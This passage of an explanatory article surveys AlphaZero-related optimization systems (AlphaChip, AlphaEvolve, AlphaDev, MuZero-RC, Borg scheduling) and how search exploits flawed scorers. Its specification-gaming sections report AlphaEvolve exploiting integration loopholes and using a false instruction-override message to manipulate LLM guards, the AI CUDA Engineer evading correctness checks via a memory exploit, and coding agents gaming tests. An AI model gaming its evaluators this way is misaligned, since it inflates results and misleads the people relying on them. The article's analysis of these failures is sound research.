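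| Google's Ariane | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip pre-trained | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 133 macros | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Two copies, 266 macros | 0.876 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Four copies, 532 macros | Training failed | 0.707 | 0.693 |

These figures are proxy costs, so lower is better. On the original design, the pre-trained model beat Google's published result of 0.787, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues were running the program correctly. Pre-training made little difference on this design but a large one on the bigger versions, so Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving it out could put AlphaChip at a serious disadvantage.

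Even with pre-training, AlphaChip did slightly worse than simulated annealing on all three versions. The gap was larger for estimated wirelength, which was 12–14% shorter with annealing. On the largest version, AlphaChip took 189 hours and annealing took 10.

Cheng and colleagues tested Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group on 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm processes, with more mixed results. Annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip model on proxy cost in six of the nine cases and on wirelength in seven, while AlphaChip had less total delay in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts did better overall in five of six cases. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing.

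Cheng and colleagues had improved their annealing program since the first study. It runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses them nine times, each time replacing the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. Several outside researchers reproduced the annealing results. AlphaChip was less predictable. Its training could succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same design, settings and random seed.

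One limit of the study is that the released model was trained on TPU blocks, while most of the test designs were general-purpose processors. Google trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs and then uses it to place blocks for new ones, which are probably more like the ones it trained on. Cheng and colleagues also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the standard cells, because they wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper.

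### Use in TPUs and what Google has not released

Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Google also used seven in Axion, a data-centre processor. Google DeepMind reports that in all three TPU generations the AlphaChip layouts had shorter wires on average than its engineers' layouts, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. The counts end in March 2024 and exclude later TPUs.

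Google's growing use of AlphaChip for TPUs is good evidence that it produces layouts fit for manufacture, because Google's engineers had to accept each layout and had little reason to accept bad ones. Markov suggests that Google might have used inferior layouts to support its research. Goldie and colleagues call that suggestion absurd, given how much Google spends on TPUs. But AlphaChip's use in TPUs does not show that it did better than simulated annealing or a commercial placer would have done on the same blocks.

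Goldie and colleagues describe an internal study from May 2020 that comes closer to answering this. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced each one, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat another on 15, lost on one and tied on four. The design was sensible, but Google has not published the measurements, and Goldie and colleagues say that software licences forbid public comparisons with commercial tools. They report no result for simulated annealing.

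The two sides also disagree about how much Google has released. Goldie and colleagues say the code is fully open, but the proxy calculation and the original standard-cell placer come only as compiled programs. They complain that the San Diego team did not share the files needed to check its 45 nm results. The updated assessment comes with public data and scripts, except for confidential details of the 12 nm process. Google has not released the TPU blocks from the *Nature* paper or the human layouts it used for comparison.

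Without those blocks, nobody outside Google can test whether simulated annealing or a current commercial placer would match AlphaChip on the chips it was built for. Cheng and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results. Goldie and colleagues say that another team at Google reproduced the results before the company released the code. On the designs outsiders can test, the evidence favours the older methods, especially after accounting for computing time.

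### Logic circuits and the IWLS contest

A separate Google DeepMind chip-design project works on a circuit's logic instead of its layout. It aims to find logic gates and connections that compute a given function quickly, using little space and energy. Google DeepMind describes a "circuit neural network" whose nodes stand for logic gates and whose connections stand for wires. Training determines which gates to connect.

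The team then improved the circuits with simulated annealing. It won the 2023 programming contest of the International Workshop on Logic & Synthesis (IWLS) with this combination, finding the best solution to 82% of the problems.

The team also treated circuit improvement as a game for AlphaZero. But Google DeepMind credits the contest win to circuit neural networks and annealing and reports no separate result for AlphaZero, so the win isn't evidence that AlphaZero's search helped.

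Checking whether a small logic circuit is correct is easier than judging a layout. A circuit with ten inputs has only 1,024 input combinations, so a computer can test them all. The circuit's speed and energy use are harder to predict from the logic alone, because they also depend on where the gates and wires are on the chip.

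## How search exploits errors in its scorer or simulator

AlphaZero's search favours the moves that score best. If the scorer makes mistakes, some of the highest-scoring candidates will be good and others will be overrated. A larger search examines more candidates, so it is more likely to find one whose score is badly wrong. Researchers call it specification gaming when a program scores well by the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. This can happen without any intent by the program, because it only has to pick the highest score.

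This can happen with any method that selects by score. The most striking documented cases come from evolutionary programs, which are not descended from AlphaZero. They alter candidates, keep the best-scoring ones and repeat.

### Choosing the best of many

Suppose each candidate has a true value V, and the scorer outputs U = V + X, where X is a measurement error. Let V and X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scorer is then right on average, and a candidate picked at random has a true value of 0 on average.

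U also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates averages about 1.41 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5. V and X have the same spread, so on average half of that score, about 1.8, is true value and the other half is error.

| Candidates examined | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect scorer |
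|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The larger search finds a better candidate, but it also nearly doubles the overstatement, from about 1.8 to 3.4. Anyone who sees only the scores will think the gain is twice as large as it is.

If the error has standard deviation s, the real share of the winner's score is 1/(1 + s²). With s = 2, a fifth of the score is real. The share also falls when the candidates' true values become more similar while the errors stay the same size, as often happens late in an optimization. The same problem arises when AlphaChip uses its placement proxy to choose among good layouts.

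### Rare, very large errors

In the example above, more search always helps. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this depends on the shape of the error distribution. It compares light-tailed errors, such as those of a bell curve, with heavy-tailed ones, where the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem about candidates that score above a threshold t. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite average, and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. Then, as t rises, the average true value of the candidates above the threshold approaches the average over all candidates, so selecting for an extremely high score becomes no better than choosing at random. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure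 stops being a good one when people make it a target.

If the scorer's errors are light-tailed, a candidate with a very high score is usually good as well as overrated, but if they are heavy-tailed, the score usually comes from one enormous error and depends little on the candidate's true value.

A rare bug in a scorer can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random amount between 0 and a million to its score. A search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a candidate, so its winner's true value still averages about 1.6. A search of a million includes about 1,000 of them and picks the one with the largest bonus, whose true value averages 0, so the whole gain from searching is lost.

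Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that V has no upper limit and the errors are independent of V and have light enough tails. They examined two reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too.

Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value, but Kwa and colleagues say this does not seem to hold in practice. If the changes that inflate the score also make the candidate worse, its true value can fall even when every error is small. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which training a model on an imperfect reward eventually reduced its performance on the true objective.

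### Six kinds of scorer

The scorers below are in rough order of how much can go wrong, starting with the safest.

| Scorer | What a high score establishes | What a search can exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | The answer meets the formal statement for every input | A bug in the checker, or a statement that differs from the intended one | AlphaTensor's cube, the Lean kernel |
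| Exhaustive tests | The output is right in every possible case | A missing case, or a wrong expected answer | AlphaDev's 13 orderings of three numbers |
| Sampled tests | The output is right on the inputs tested | Any untested input | The 80 inputs for AlphaDev's VarInt decoder |
| Physical measurement | What happened on one machine under certain conditions | Noise, faults in the measuring set-up, unusual conditions | AlphaTensor's timings on one chip |
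| Proxy metric | The value of a stand-in quantity | Any gap between the stand-in and the real aim | PSNR, AlphaChip's proxy cost |
| Simulator | What would happen under the simulator's rules | Any difference from reality, which can grow with each simulated step | Physics software, MuZero's learned dynamics model |

This order has exceptions. A Go simulator is exact because the rules fully define the game, and a carelessly designed proxy can be worse than a good physics simulator. Many projects also combine several kinds, as AlphaDev did with tests and timings.

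Tests can also be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for programs that write code, identifies nine problems whose tests accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the instructions. Some of these tests require a 0 where the instructions specify positive integers. An honest solution will probably fail such tests, and the coding programs gamed the tests much more often on these problems than on the others.

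### Loopholes in the AlphaEvolve mathematics study

AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best of those start the next round. Its predecessor, FunSearch, also evolved code. Tao, in *math discovery at scale*, describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of more traditional optimization tools.

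Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In most experiments, each evolved program searched for the best mathematical object it could find within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

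The team also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve scored well through loopholes in the evaluator. The clearest case was the first problem they attempted, which asks how well a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. For a function f, the score is the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

over all shifts t from 0 to 1. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

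Numerical integration is easy to exploit because it samples a function at a limited number of points. If an evaluator samples at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, a function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else gets the same result as a constant 1, although its true integral is 0. The false scores were easy to recognize because mathematicians had already proved that the true score can't exceed 0.411, but engineering problems seldom have a proven limit like this.

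For several related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on intervals of fixed width. A computer can integrate these exactly with a finite sum, so the search has no errors between sample points to exploit. AlphaEvolve then improved the known bounds on all of these problems. For one of them, a function with 50,000 steps raised the bound to 0.961, compared with 0.902 in the best independent work. Georgiev and colleagues recommend the same restriction for the first problem but do not report trying it.

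Similar loopholes arise when a condition has to hold everywhere, for example when a function must never be negative. An evaluator that checks only a grid of points misses any dip below zero between them. Rounding also causes errors. On one problem, the team compared an evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic with one that used exact fractions. Exact fractions remove the rounding errors, but each evaluation takes longer, so the search can try fewer candidates.

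Sometimes the team relied on a proof at the end instead of making the evaluator stricter. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The evaluator added up the overlaps between the spheres, and rounding usually leaves a tiny total even when the arrangement is good. The team accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and then proved that the approximate arrangement can be turned into an exact one.

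Another solution is to make sure that any error lowers the score. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, and the team tried a three-dimensional version with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator computed the largest shape that could follow it. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the team wrote an evaluator that counted a small piece of the shape only if it provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. The best shape has a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with the team's estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates. The guaranteed figure is slightly too low, but a search can't raise its score by exploiting an error in that direction.

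None of this helps with inputs the evaluator never tests. In one problem, the goal is to use as few rectangular tiles as possible to cover an n × n grid except for exactly one cell in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for those sizes, including one with 2,112 tiles for n = 2,025, where an easy method needs 4,048. Its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

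On a problem about sums and products of sets, AlphaEvolve appeared to beat a known rate of growth. The team concluded that the advantage came from testing fairly small sets and would disappear for very large ones.

### Language models inside the evaluator

The evaluators were weakest when they relied on other language models. In one experiment, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function. They could pay to learn its value at a point, or pay more to question a language model that had the formula. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the model, so the team used a very cheap one. The best programs asked questions whose wording made the model reveal the formula.

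The team then limited the model to yes-or-no answers. This largely stopped the leak, but the model often gave wrong answers, so the results were still unreliable.

In another experiment, three cheap language models played the guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models could not reliably answer the strategy's convoluted questions. After many changes of wording, a program achieved a perfect score with a message that falsely claimed to override the guards' instructions and told them to answer truthfully. AlphaEvolve had already solved the puzzle, but this program won the full prize by manipulating the models that simulated the guards.

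*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later AlphaEvolve project, argues that the evolved code can take any form if the checker is correct. But it leaves mathematicians to design a score that reflects the intended problem and to prove any general claim.

### The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system uses language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. It performs a task similar to AlphaDev's but does not descend from AlphaZero. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

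The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they did not do what they were supposed to. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside tests failed to confirm the speed-ups, and Sakana acknowledged the problem.

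*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common exploit of this type, a kernel that does nothing. If the evaluation program computes the right answer for comparison and then releases the memory that holds it, the computer may assign the same memory to the kernel's output. The evaluator then reads the right answer there and records a running time close to zero. Because speed-up is the old time divided by the new one, this produces an enormous score, much like the rare bug in the earlier example.

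The lab also found kernels that called existing library routines instead of doing the calculation in new code, and programs that included a new kernel but never ran it. Both produce correct output, so testing only the output doesn't detect them.

AlphaTensor also received a reward for measured speed, but its moves were lists of coefficients, which can't read or change the checker's memory. The AI CUDA Engineer's moves, by contrast, were programs that ran alongside the evaluator. Sakana made its evaluator more robust and closed many of the loopholes, but said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The original claim of 10 to 100 times speedups relied on the faulty evaluator, so it doesn't reliably show how fast the correct kernels were.

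*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) observes that when developers find an exploit, they usually remove the result and repair that one test, but exploits of the same type keep appearing in other tests.

A plausibility check can catch exploits that nobody has seen before. For example, a processor that reads two terabytes of memory per second needs at least a millisecond to read two gigabytes. If a kernel has to read that much data and appears to finish in a hundredth of a millisecond, the measurement is wrong. The check only catches impossible results, so a false speed-up of 20% would probably pass.

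### Molecules that chemists cannot make

A score can also leave out something that people need. Chemists use generative models to propose molecules with desirable properties, and a program scores each proposal. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) took three generators and 14 scoring functions from an existing benchmark and examined whether the best-scoring molecules could be made. One generator was a neural network that writes molecules as text, the other two were genetic algorithms, and none used AlphaZero's search.

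The study multiplied each score by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how easy the molecule is to make. This increased the share of top candidates that were feasible. The estimate is itself a proxy, so a generator could favour molecules that only appear easy to make.

### Errors in simulators

Simulator exploits are much older than AlphaEvolve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects accounts from researchers who evolved virtual creatures, programs and hardware designs. It reports that evolution often amplified small flaws in the simulated physics, usually ones the researchers had not known about.

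One simulator in the collection used Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for typical motion, but it adds energy to vibrations. For a mass on a spring that vibrates f times a second, each step of h seconds multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfh)². With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that vibrates once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. If it vibrates ten times a second, its energy grows about 50-fold each second. Human designers might never simulate such a fast vibration, but a search that rewards speed or distance is likely to favour designs that gain energy from this error.

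Another simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies are more stable. This made the simulation less accurate for small creatures, and evolution exploited the errors. With long steps, for example, a foot can sink into the ground before the software detects the contact.

Researchers can remove this particular flaw by shortening the time steps or using a better integration method, but the simulation then takes longer and still differs from reality in other ways.

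MuZero's search can favour a move because its learned dynamics model wrongly predicts a good outcome. Training on real play tends to correct such errors. This requires real attempts, which are harmless in a video game but might cause damage elsewhere. Training can't correct mistakes in the game's own scoring, because MuZero treats the points it receives as correct.

### Measuring again and limiting the search

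Measuring a candidate again can reveal an overstated score if the new error is independent of the old one. The best of a million candidates in the first example scored 6.9, but new measurements of it would average 3.4, its true value. Averaging four measurements of every candidate halves the typical error and raises the share of the winner's score that reflects its true value from half to four fifths. Averaging reduces random timing noise, but not the error from a bug that affects every measurement equally.

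The check therefore has to work differently from the original scorer. For one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues calculated areas with a software library, then confirmed them by sampling large numbers of points. VMAF provided a similar check on MuZero-RC, showing a much smaller saving than PSNR did. A held-out measure like this reveals an overstated gain but doesn't produce a better candidate, and it stops being independent if engineers keep adjusting the system until it scores well on both measures.

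Testing on real hardware removes simulator errors, but the results are then specific to that hardware. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that searches exploit hardware bugs too. AlphaTensor's fast algorithms lost some of their advantage on a different chip.

Engineers can also limit the search. Stopping at 100 candidates instead of a million loses about 1.7 in true value with the normally distributed errors, but preserves about 1.6 with the rare bug. The right choice depends on how common very large errors are, which engineers often don't know in advance.

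A milder limit penalizes a policy for moving too far from a trusted starting policy. Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty, based on KL divergence, can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. If a policy behaves normally except for one output in 10,000 that gets a false score of a million, its average score rises by 100 while its behaviour barely changes. Their proof concerns the training of language models. They did not analyse the related penalty in MCTS for straying from the policy network's suggestions.

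Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. MuZero-RC's return is bounded because it is only a win or a loss, so a greatly inflated PSNR gets no more reward than a small, genuine improvement.

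## What is deployed, whether a finished product, a fixed policy or a live planner

When a search exploits flaws in its scorer, the result can cause harm only once someone uses it. How soon people notice the problem, and whether they can withdraw the result, depends largely on what engineers keep running after training.

A finished product is an object that the search produces, such as an algorithm or a chip layout, and the agent does not run afterwards. A fixed policy is a trained network that chooses actions in a running system without look-ahead search. A live planner runs look-ahead search while the system acts.

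AlphaZero was a live planner when it played Stockfish, because it ran a new search before every move. If the same network had always played its most probable move without searching, it would have been a fixed policy. A printed book of the openings AlphaZero played most often would be a finished product.

| | Finished product | Fixed policy | Live planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AlphaDev's sorting code | MuZero-RC as tested | AlphaZero in a match |
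| What people can inspect before use | The whole object | Behaviour on test cases | Behaviour on test cases, for a given amount of search |
| When an error shows | In review or testing, or else in use | When an input triggers it | When a situation triggers it |
| How people undo it | Replace every copy | Return to the old controller and redo the bad outputs | Stop the planner and repair what its actions changed |
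| What keeps choosing actions | Nothing, unless the product is itself a decision rule | The network | The network and the search |

A live planner is harder to test than a fixed policy because its choice can change with the number of simulations it has time to run. But engineers can see which moves the search considered and how it valued them, whereas a policy network gives only a probability for each move.

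### From AlphaDev's assembly code to millions of users

AlphaDev's training took at most two days and produced some short assembly programs. People did all the work after that. Mankowitz and colleagues reverse-engineered the programs into C++, the language of the library they wanted to improve. The assembly programs were written for x86 processors, while a C++ version could also run on ARM chips.

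AlphaDev's tests checked its assembly programs on every ordering of three, four or five numbers, but users run the machine code that a compiler produces from the C++ translation. The guarantee from those tests applies to this code only if engineers repeat them on the translated routines, which takes a fraction of a second.

Marco Gelmi, one of the AlphaDev researchers, submitted the patch to LLVM's developers on 24 January 2022. He included benchmarks from three types of processor and a note that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. The reviewers had about eleven weeks to examine the patch before Klauser added it to the library in April.

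Not all the reviewers examined the code closely. Two days after Gelmi's submission, Arthur O'Dwyer commented in the review thread for the patch Klauser later added. He discussed the weak benchmark results for sorting four numbers, but wrote that he had only "glanced briefly" at the code. On LLVM's review page, a developer asked for tests on other kinds of data and remarked that the existing sorting tests "might be lacking quite a bit". These were early comments, and Klauser's final commit message lists two individual reviewers and the library's review group. Still, the best evidence that the routines sort correctly is the exhaustive testing, which does not depend on how carefully anyone read the code.

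Mankowitz and colleagues put the library's users at several million and estimate that programs call the routines trillions of times a day. The second figure is rough, but its scale is plausible for a standard sorting function. AlphaDev stopped after two days and did not have to run again for any of these calls, yet its output can affect far more computers than an agent still running in a single building.

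The library's developers can still change the code. LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, for example, reorganized how the library selects the branch-free routines. Developers can withdraw a change from the source code in minutes, but users get the correction only when they update the library or, if a program contains its own compiled copy, when that program's developer rebuilds and releases it, so some old copies may never change.

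### A chip layout after manufacture

A chip layout goes through more checks than most software before anyone depends on it. Commercial design software completes and measures each AlphaChip layout, and an engineer can reject the layout at any point before manufacture, though doing so causes some delay.

Nobody can move a chip's macros after manufacture. If a signal arrives too late, the owner may be able to avoid the fault by lowering the clock speed, but this wastes some of the chip's capacity. A proper correction requires a new version of the chip. Chip designers therefore need to find serious errors before manufacture, whereas LLVM's developers can release a sorting routine and learn from users' complaints.

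AlphaEvolve has also contributed to Google's TPUs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used it to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimized. It removed some unnecessary bits by editing the circuit's description in Verilog, the usual language for such work, and TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. Design software used at a later stage found the same saving independently, so the rewrite probably made little difference to the finished chip, though it was short and in a language the designers read every day.

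In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. This circuit may have been harder to judge by eye than the previous example. Experts can't rely much on what looks right when a design is counterintuitive, so formal verification matters more. The article does not explain how engineers checked the circuit or state whether it is the one from the 2025 paper.

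### MuZero-RC without its search

MuZero-RC picks a quantization parameter (QP), which sets the level of compression, for every frame of every video, so there is no single finished product that an engineer could approve in advance.

All of MuZero-RC's published savings come from a fixed policy that had learned to imitate a search. During training, Mandhane and colleagues ran 200 tree-search simulations per frame. At 30 frames per second, a five-second clip has 150 frames and needs 30,000 simulations, each of which runs parts of the neural network. They switched the search off for the published evaluation because rate control should be quick in practice, they explain, and used the QP to which the policy network gave the highest probability.

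They report no results with the search left on, so it is unclear how much compression the shortcut gave up.

The published evidence also doesn't establish whether YouTube runs the search or only the trained network. Mandhane and colleagues write that their agent is ready for use in the encoder, without specifying whether they mean the network alone. DeepMind reports that MuZero-RC replaced the encoder's own rate control on part of YouTube's live traffic and chose the compression level for each frame. It credits MuZero's success in general to search and a learned model, but doesn't mention whether the deployed version searches. The need for speed makes a fixed policy more likely, but a slower search could be worthwhile for popular videos because the bitrate saving recurs with every view.

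A fixed policy is hard to inspect because its decisions depend on many network weights that nobody can read as rules. Engineers can test it on thousands of videos, as Mandhane and colleagues did. But DeepMind points out that the agent has to handle completely new videos after deployment, while a board game is a single known environment. MuZero's poor compression of slideshows was a failure of this kind.

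The outputs are easier to control than the network. A program can measure the size and quality of each encoded video before viewers receive it. If a result is poor, YouTube can encode the video again with the old controller, provided it has kept the original upload. Each bad decision affects one video, and switching off the network immediately prevents further bad decisions. However, automatic checks will miss any fault that the quality measure does not register.

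### AlphaZero on Borg

Google has tried two different approaches to Borg, its data-centre scheduler. Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its cores are idle, no further job fits. Engineers call the idle cores stranded resources.

Google DeepMind says that Borg had relied on hand-written rules meant to work reasonably well for any mix of jobs. AlphaZero learned to recognize patterns in the incoming jobs and make decisions with good long-term results. According to the current version of the company's June 2023 article, AlphaZero cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19% in "experimental trials".

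AIPressRoom's repost, *Optimising computer systems with more generalised AI tools*, preserves an older wording of the article. It describes "experimental trials in production" and refers to the amount of underused hardware instead of the proportion. A trial in production would have scheduled real jobs, and a mistake could have delayed them. But Google DeepMind's own version no longer includes "in production", and the older wording comes from a copy on another site, so it is safest to treat the trials as experiments of unknown extent.

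Neither version explains what form the system took. Both describe AlphaZero as creating rules tailored to different workloads, which might mean a finished set of rules, but also as learning to make decisions, which sounds more like a policy network or a live planner. An outsider therefore can't tell how engineers would have inspected or overruled its choices.

### How AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule

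AlphaEvolve searches for a program that makes the decisions, instead of training a network to make them. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The marked code can be very crude at first, even a function that always returns the same number. The rest of the program stays fixed. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

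1. It takes one program from a database to improve, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the code to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the new program. It can start with small, easy tests and drop the program if it fails them.
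5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's language models, a fast one for large numbers of suggestions and a more capable one for occasional better ones. Its database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the highest scorer, so that the search does not get stuck on one idea. To test whether building on earlier programs helps, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time. The results were worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one. AlphaEvolve therefore relies on its earlier attempts as well as the language model's knowledge.

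For Borg, an early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in use. It could change only a function that gives each machine a score for a given job. Let c be the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve arrived at this rule:

Score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up CPU and memory in equal proportions. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

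| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 cores, 4 GB |
| C | 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

Machine B ranks last because the job would leave it with 12 free cores but almost no free memory. Machine C ranks first, although a person packing boxes might prefer to fill machine A.

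An engineer can work all this out by hand, and can also find weaknesses. For example, the rule divides by c, so it fails if a job requests no CPU. The published code also calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but they are the shares the job would take. Both problems are easy to spot in seven lines of code, whereas a comparable flaw in a policy network might go unnoticed until a job triggered it.

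The rule also only helps to rank machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room for it, which is why Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

AlphaEvolve's evaluation function ran each candidate in a simulator built from past records of Google's workloads and machines, so the winning rule might have exploited a peculiarity of the simulator or the records. The team tested the rule on more recent data that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. Google then deployed it across its entire fleet, where measurements confirmed the gain. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been in production for more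 than a year.

The 0.7% is an average share of all computing resources, while AlphaZero's 19% is the largest observed cut in the underused part, so the two can't be compared directly. If 4% of the hardware were underused, cutting that by 19% would free 0.76% of the total.

Novikov and colleagues report that they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. They don't publish the performance comparison or name AlphaZero as the alternative, so it is unclear whether the code beat the system from the 2023 trials. The other reasons don't depend on that comparison, since the formula is clearly easier to understand than a neural network.

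### Inspection and delay against scale and irreversibility

People can examine a finished product for as long as they like once the search is over, which can make this form seem safe. Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. During the search, they compared each new version with the original on random inputs, which can miss rare errors. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This was practical for one program, but nobody could do it for each of the QPs that MuZero-RC chooses.

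The Borg projects come close to a fair test of this view, because both approaches would have scheduled the same kind of jobs on the same kind of machines. At roughly equal scale, the people responsible for the system preferred readable code. But the AlphaEvolve rule still makes choices every time a job arrives, and it counts as a finished product only because AlphaEvolve no longer changes it. Its safety comes from being short and from ranking only the machines that Borg has already approved, advantages that a frozen neural network with free control over the data centre would lack.

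Wider deployment can outweigh better inspection. If careful review lowers the chance of a serious fault from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the product then runs in 1,000 times as many places, the expected number of places with the fault is ten times as high. Almost any test on sample inputs would miss a fault that affects one call in a trillion, but in a routine that runs two trillion times a day, the fault would occur about twice a day. It is therefore very important that AlphaDev's sorting routines can be tested exhaustively. Its VarInt decoder, which AlphaDev tested on only 80 inputs, would need much more checking before a similar release.

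The form of a deployed system also doesn't determine how cautiously it is released. DeepMind introduced MuZero-RC on a portion of YouTube's traffic, where a fault would have affected only some viewers. Novikov and colleagues describe no intermediate stage for the Borg rule before it went to the whole fleet, although Google could have replaced it quickly. A chip can't be replaced quickly, and its makers can learn little from early users, so a finished product of that kind needs the strictest checks before release.

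A finished product can also become outdated. AlphaEvolve's rule suits the workloads and machines that Google had when it ran the search, and the rule will stay the same even if those change. AlphaZero was appealing for Borg because it could adapt its rules to different workloads. With fixed code, somebody has to keep measuring the results and start a new search when they get worse.

Google is starting new searches more often and finishing them sooner. With AlphaEvolve, one team tuned a kernel for TPUs in days instead of months, and the result cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AlphaEvolve a core part of its infrastructure. In two days, AlphaEvolve had found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, which had previously taken people months. Those months also gave engineers time to understand what they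 were building. If finished products multiply faster than the people who can check them, each one will get less of the inspection that makes this form of deployment attractive.

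## Game-derived planners that control physical equipment

Few systems descended from AlphaZero or MuZero have controlled physical equipment such as radars, car brakes or power-line switches, and the known cases are mostly simulations and short trials. Software that controls such equipment can do harm before anyone has time to replace it, whereas a bad choice by Google's scheduling rule wastes some computing capacity.

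| System | Link to the game agents | What it controlled | Furthest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUµ, 2020 | Modified MuZero, according to the US Air Force | The radar of a spy plane | One training flight |
| Grid-switching agents, 2022 and 2026 | AlphaZero's search and training, with changes | Connections in a model power grid | Simulation |
| Self-driving planner, 2025 | AlphaGo's form of tree search | A car's speed | 268 miles of road tests with a safety driver |
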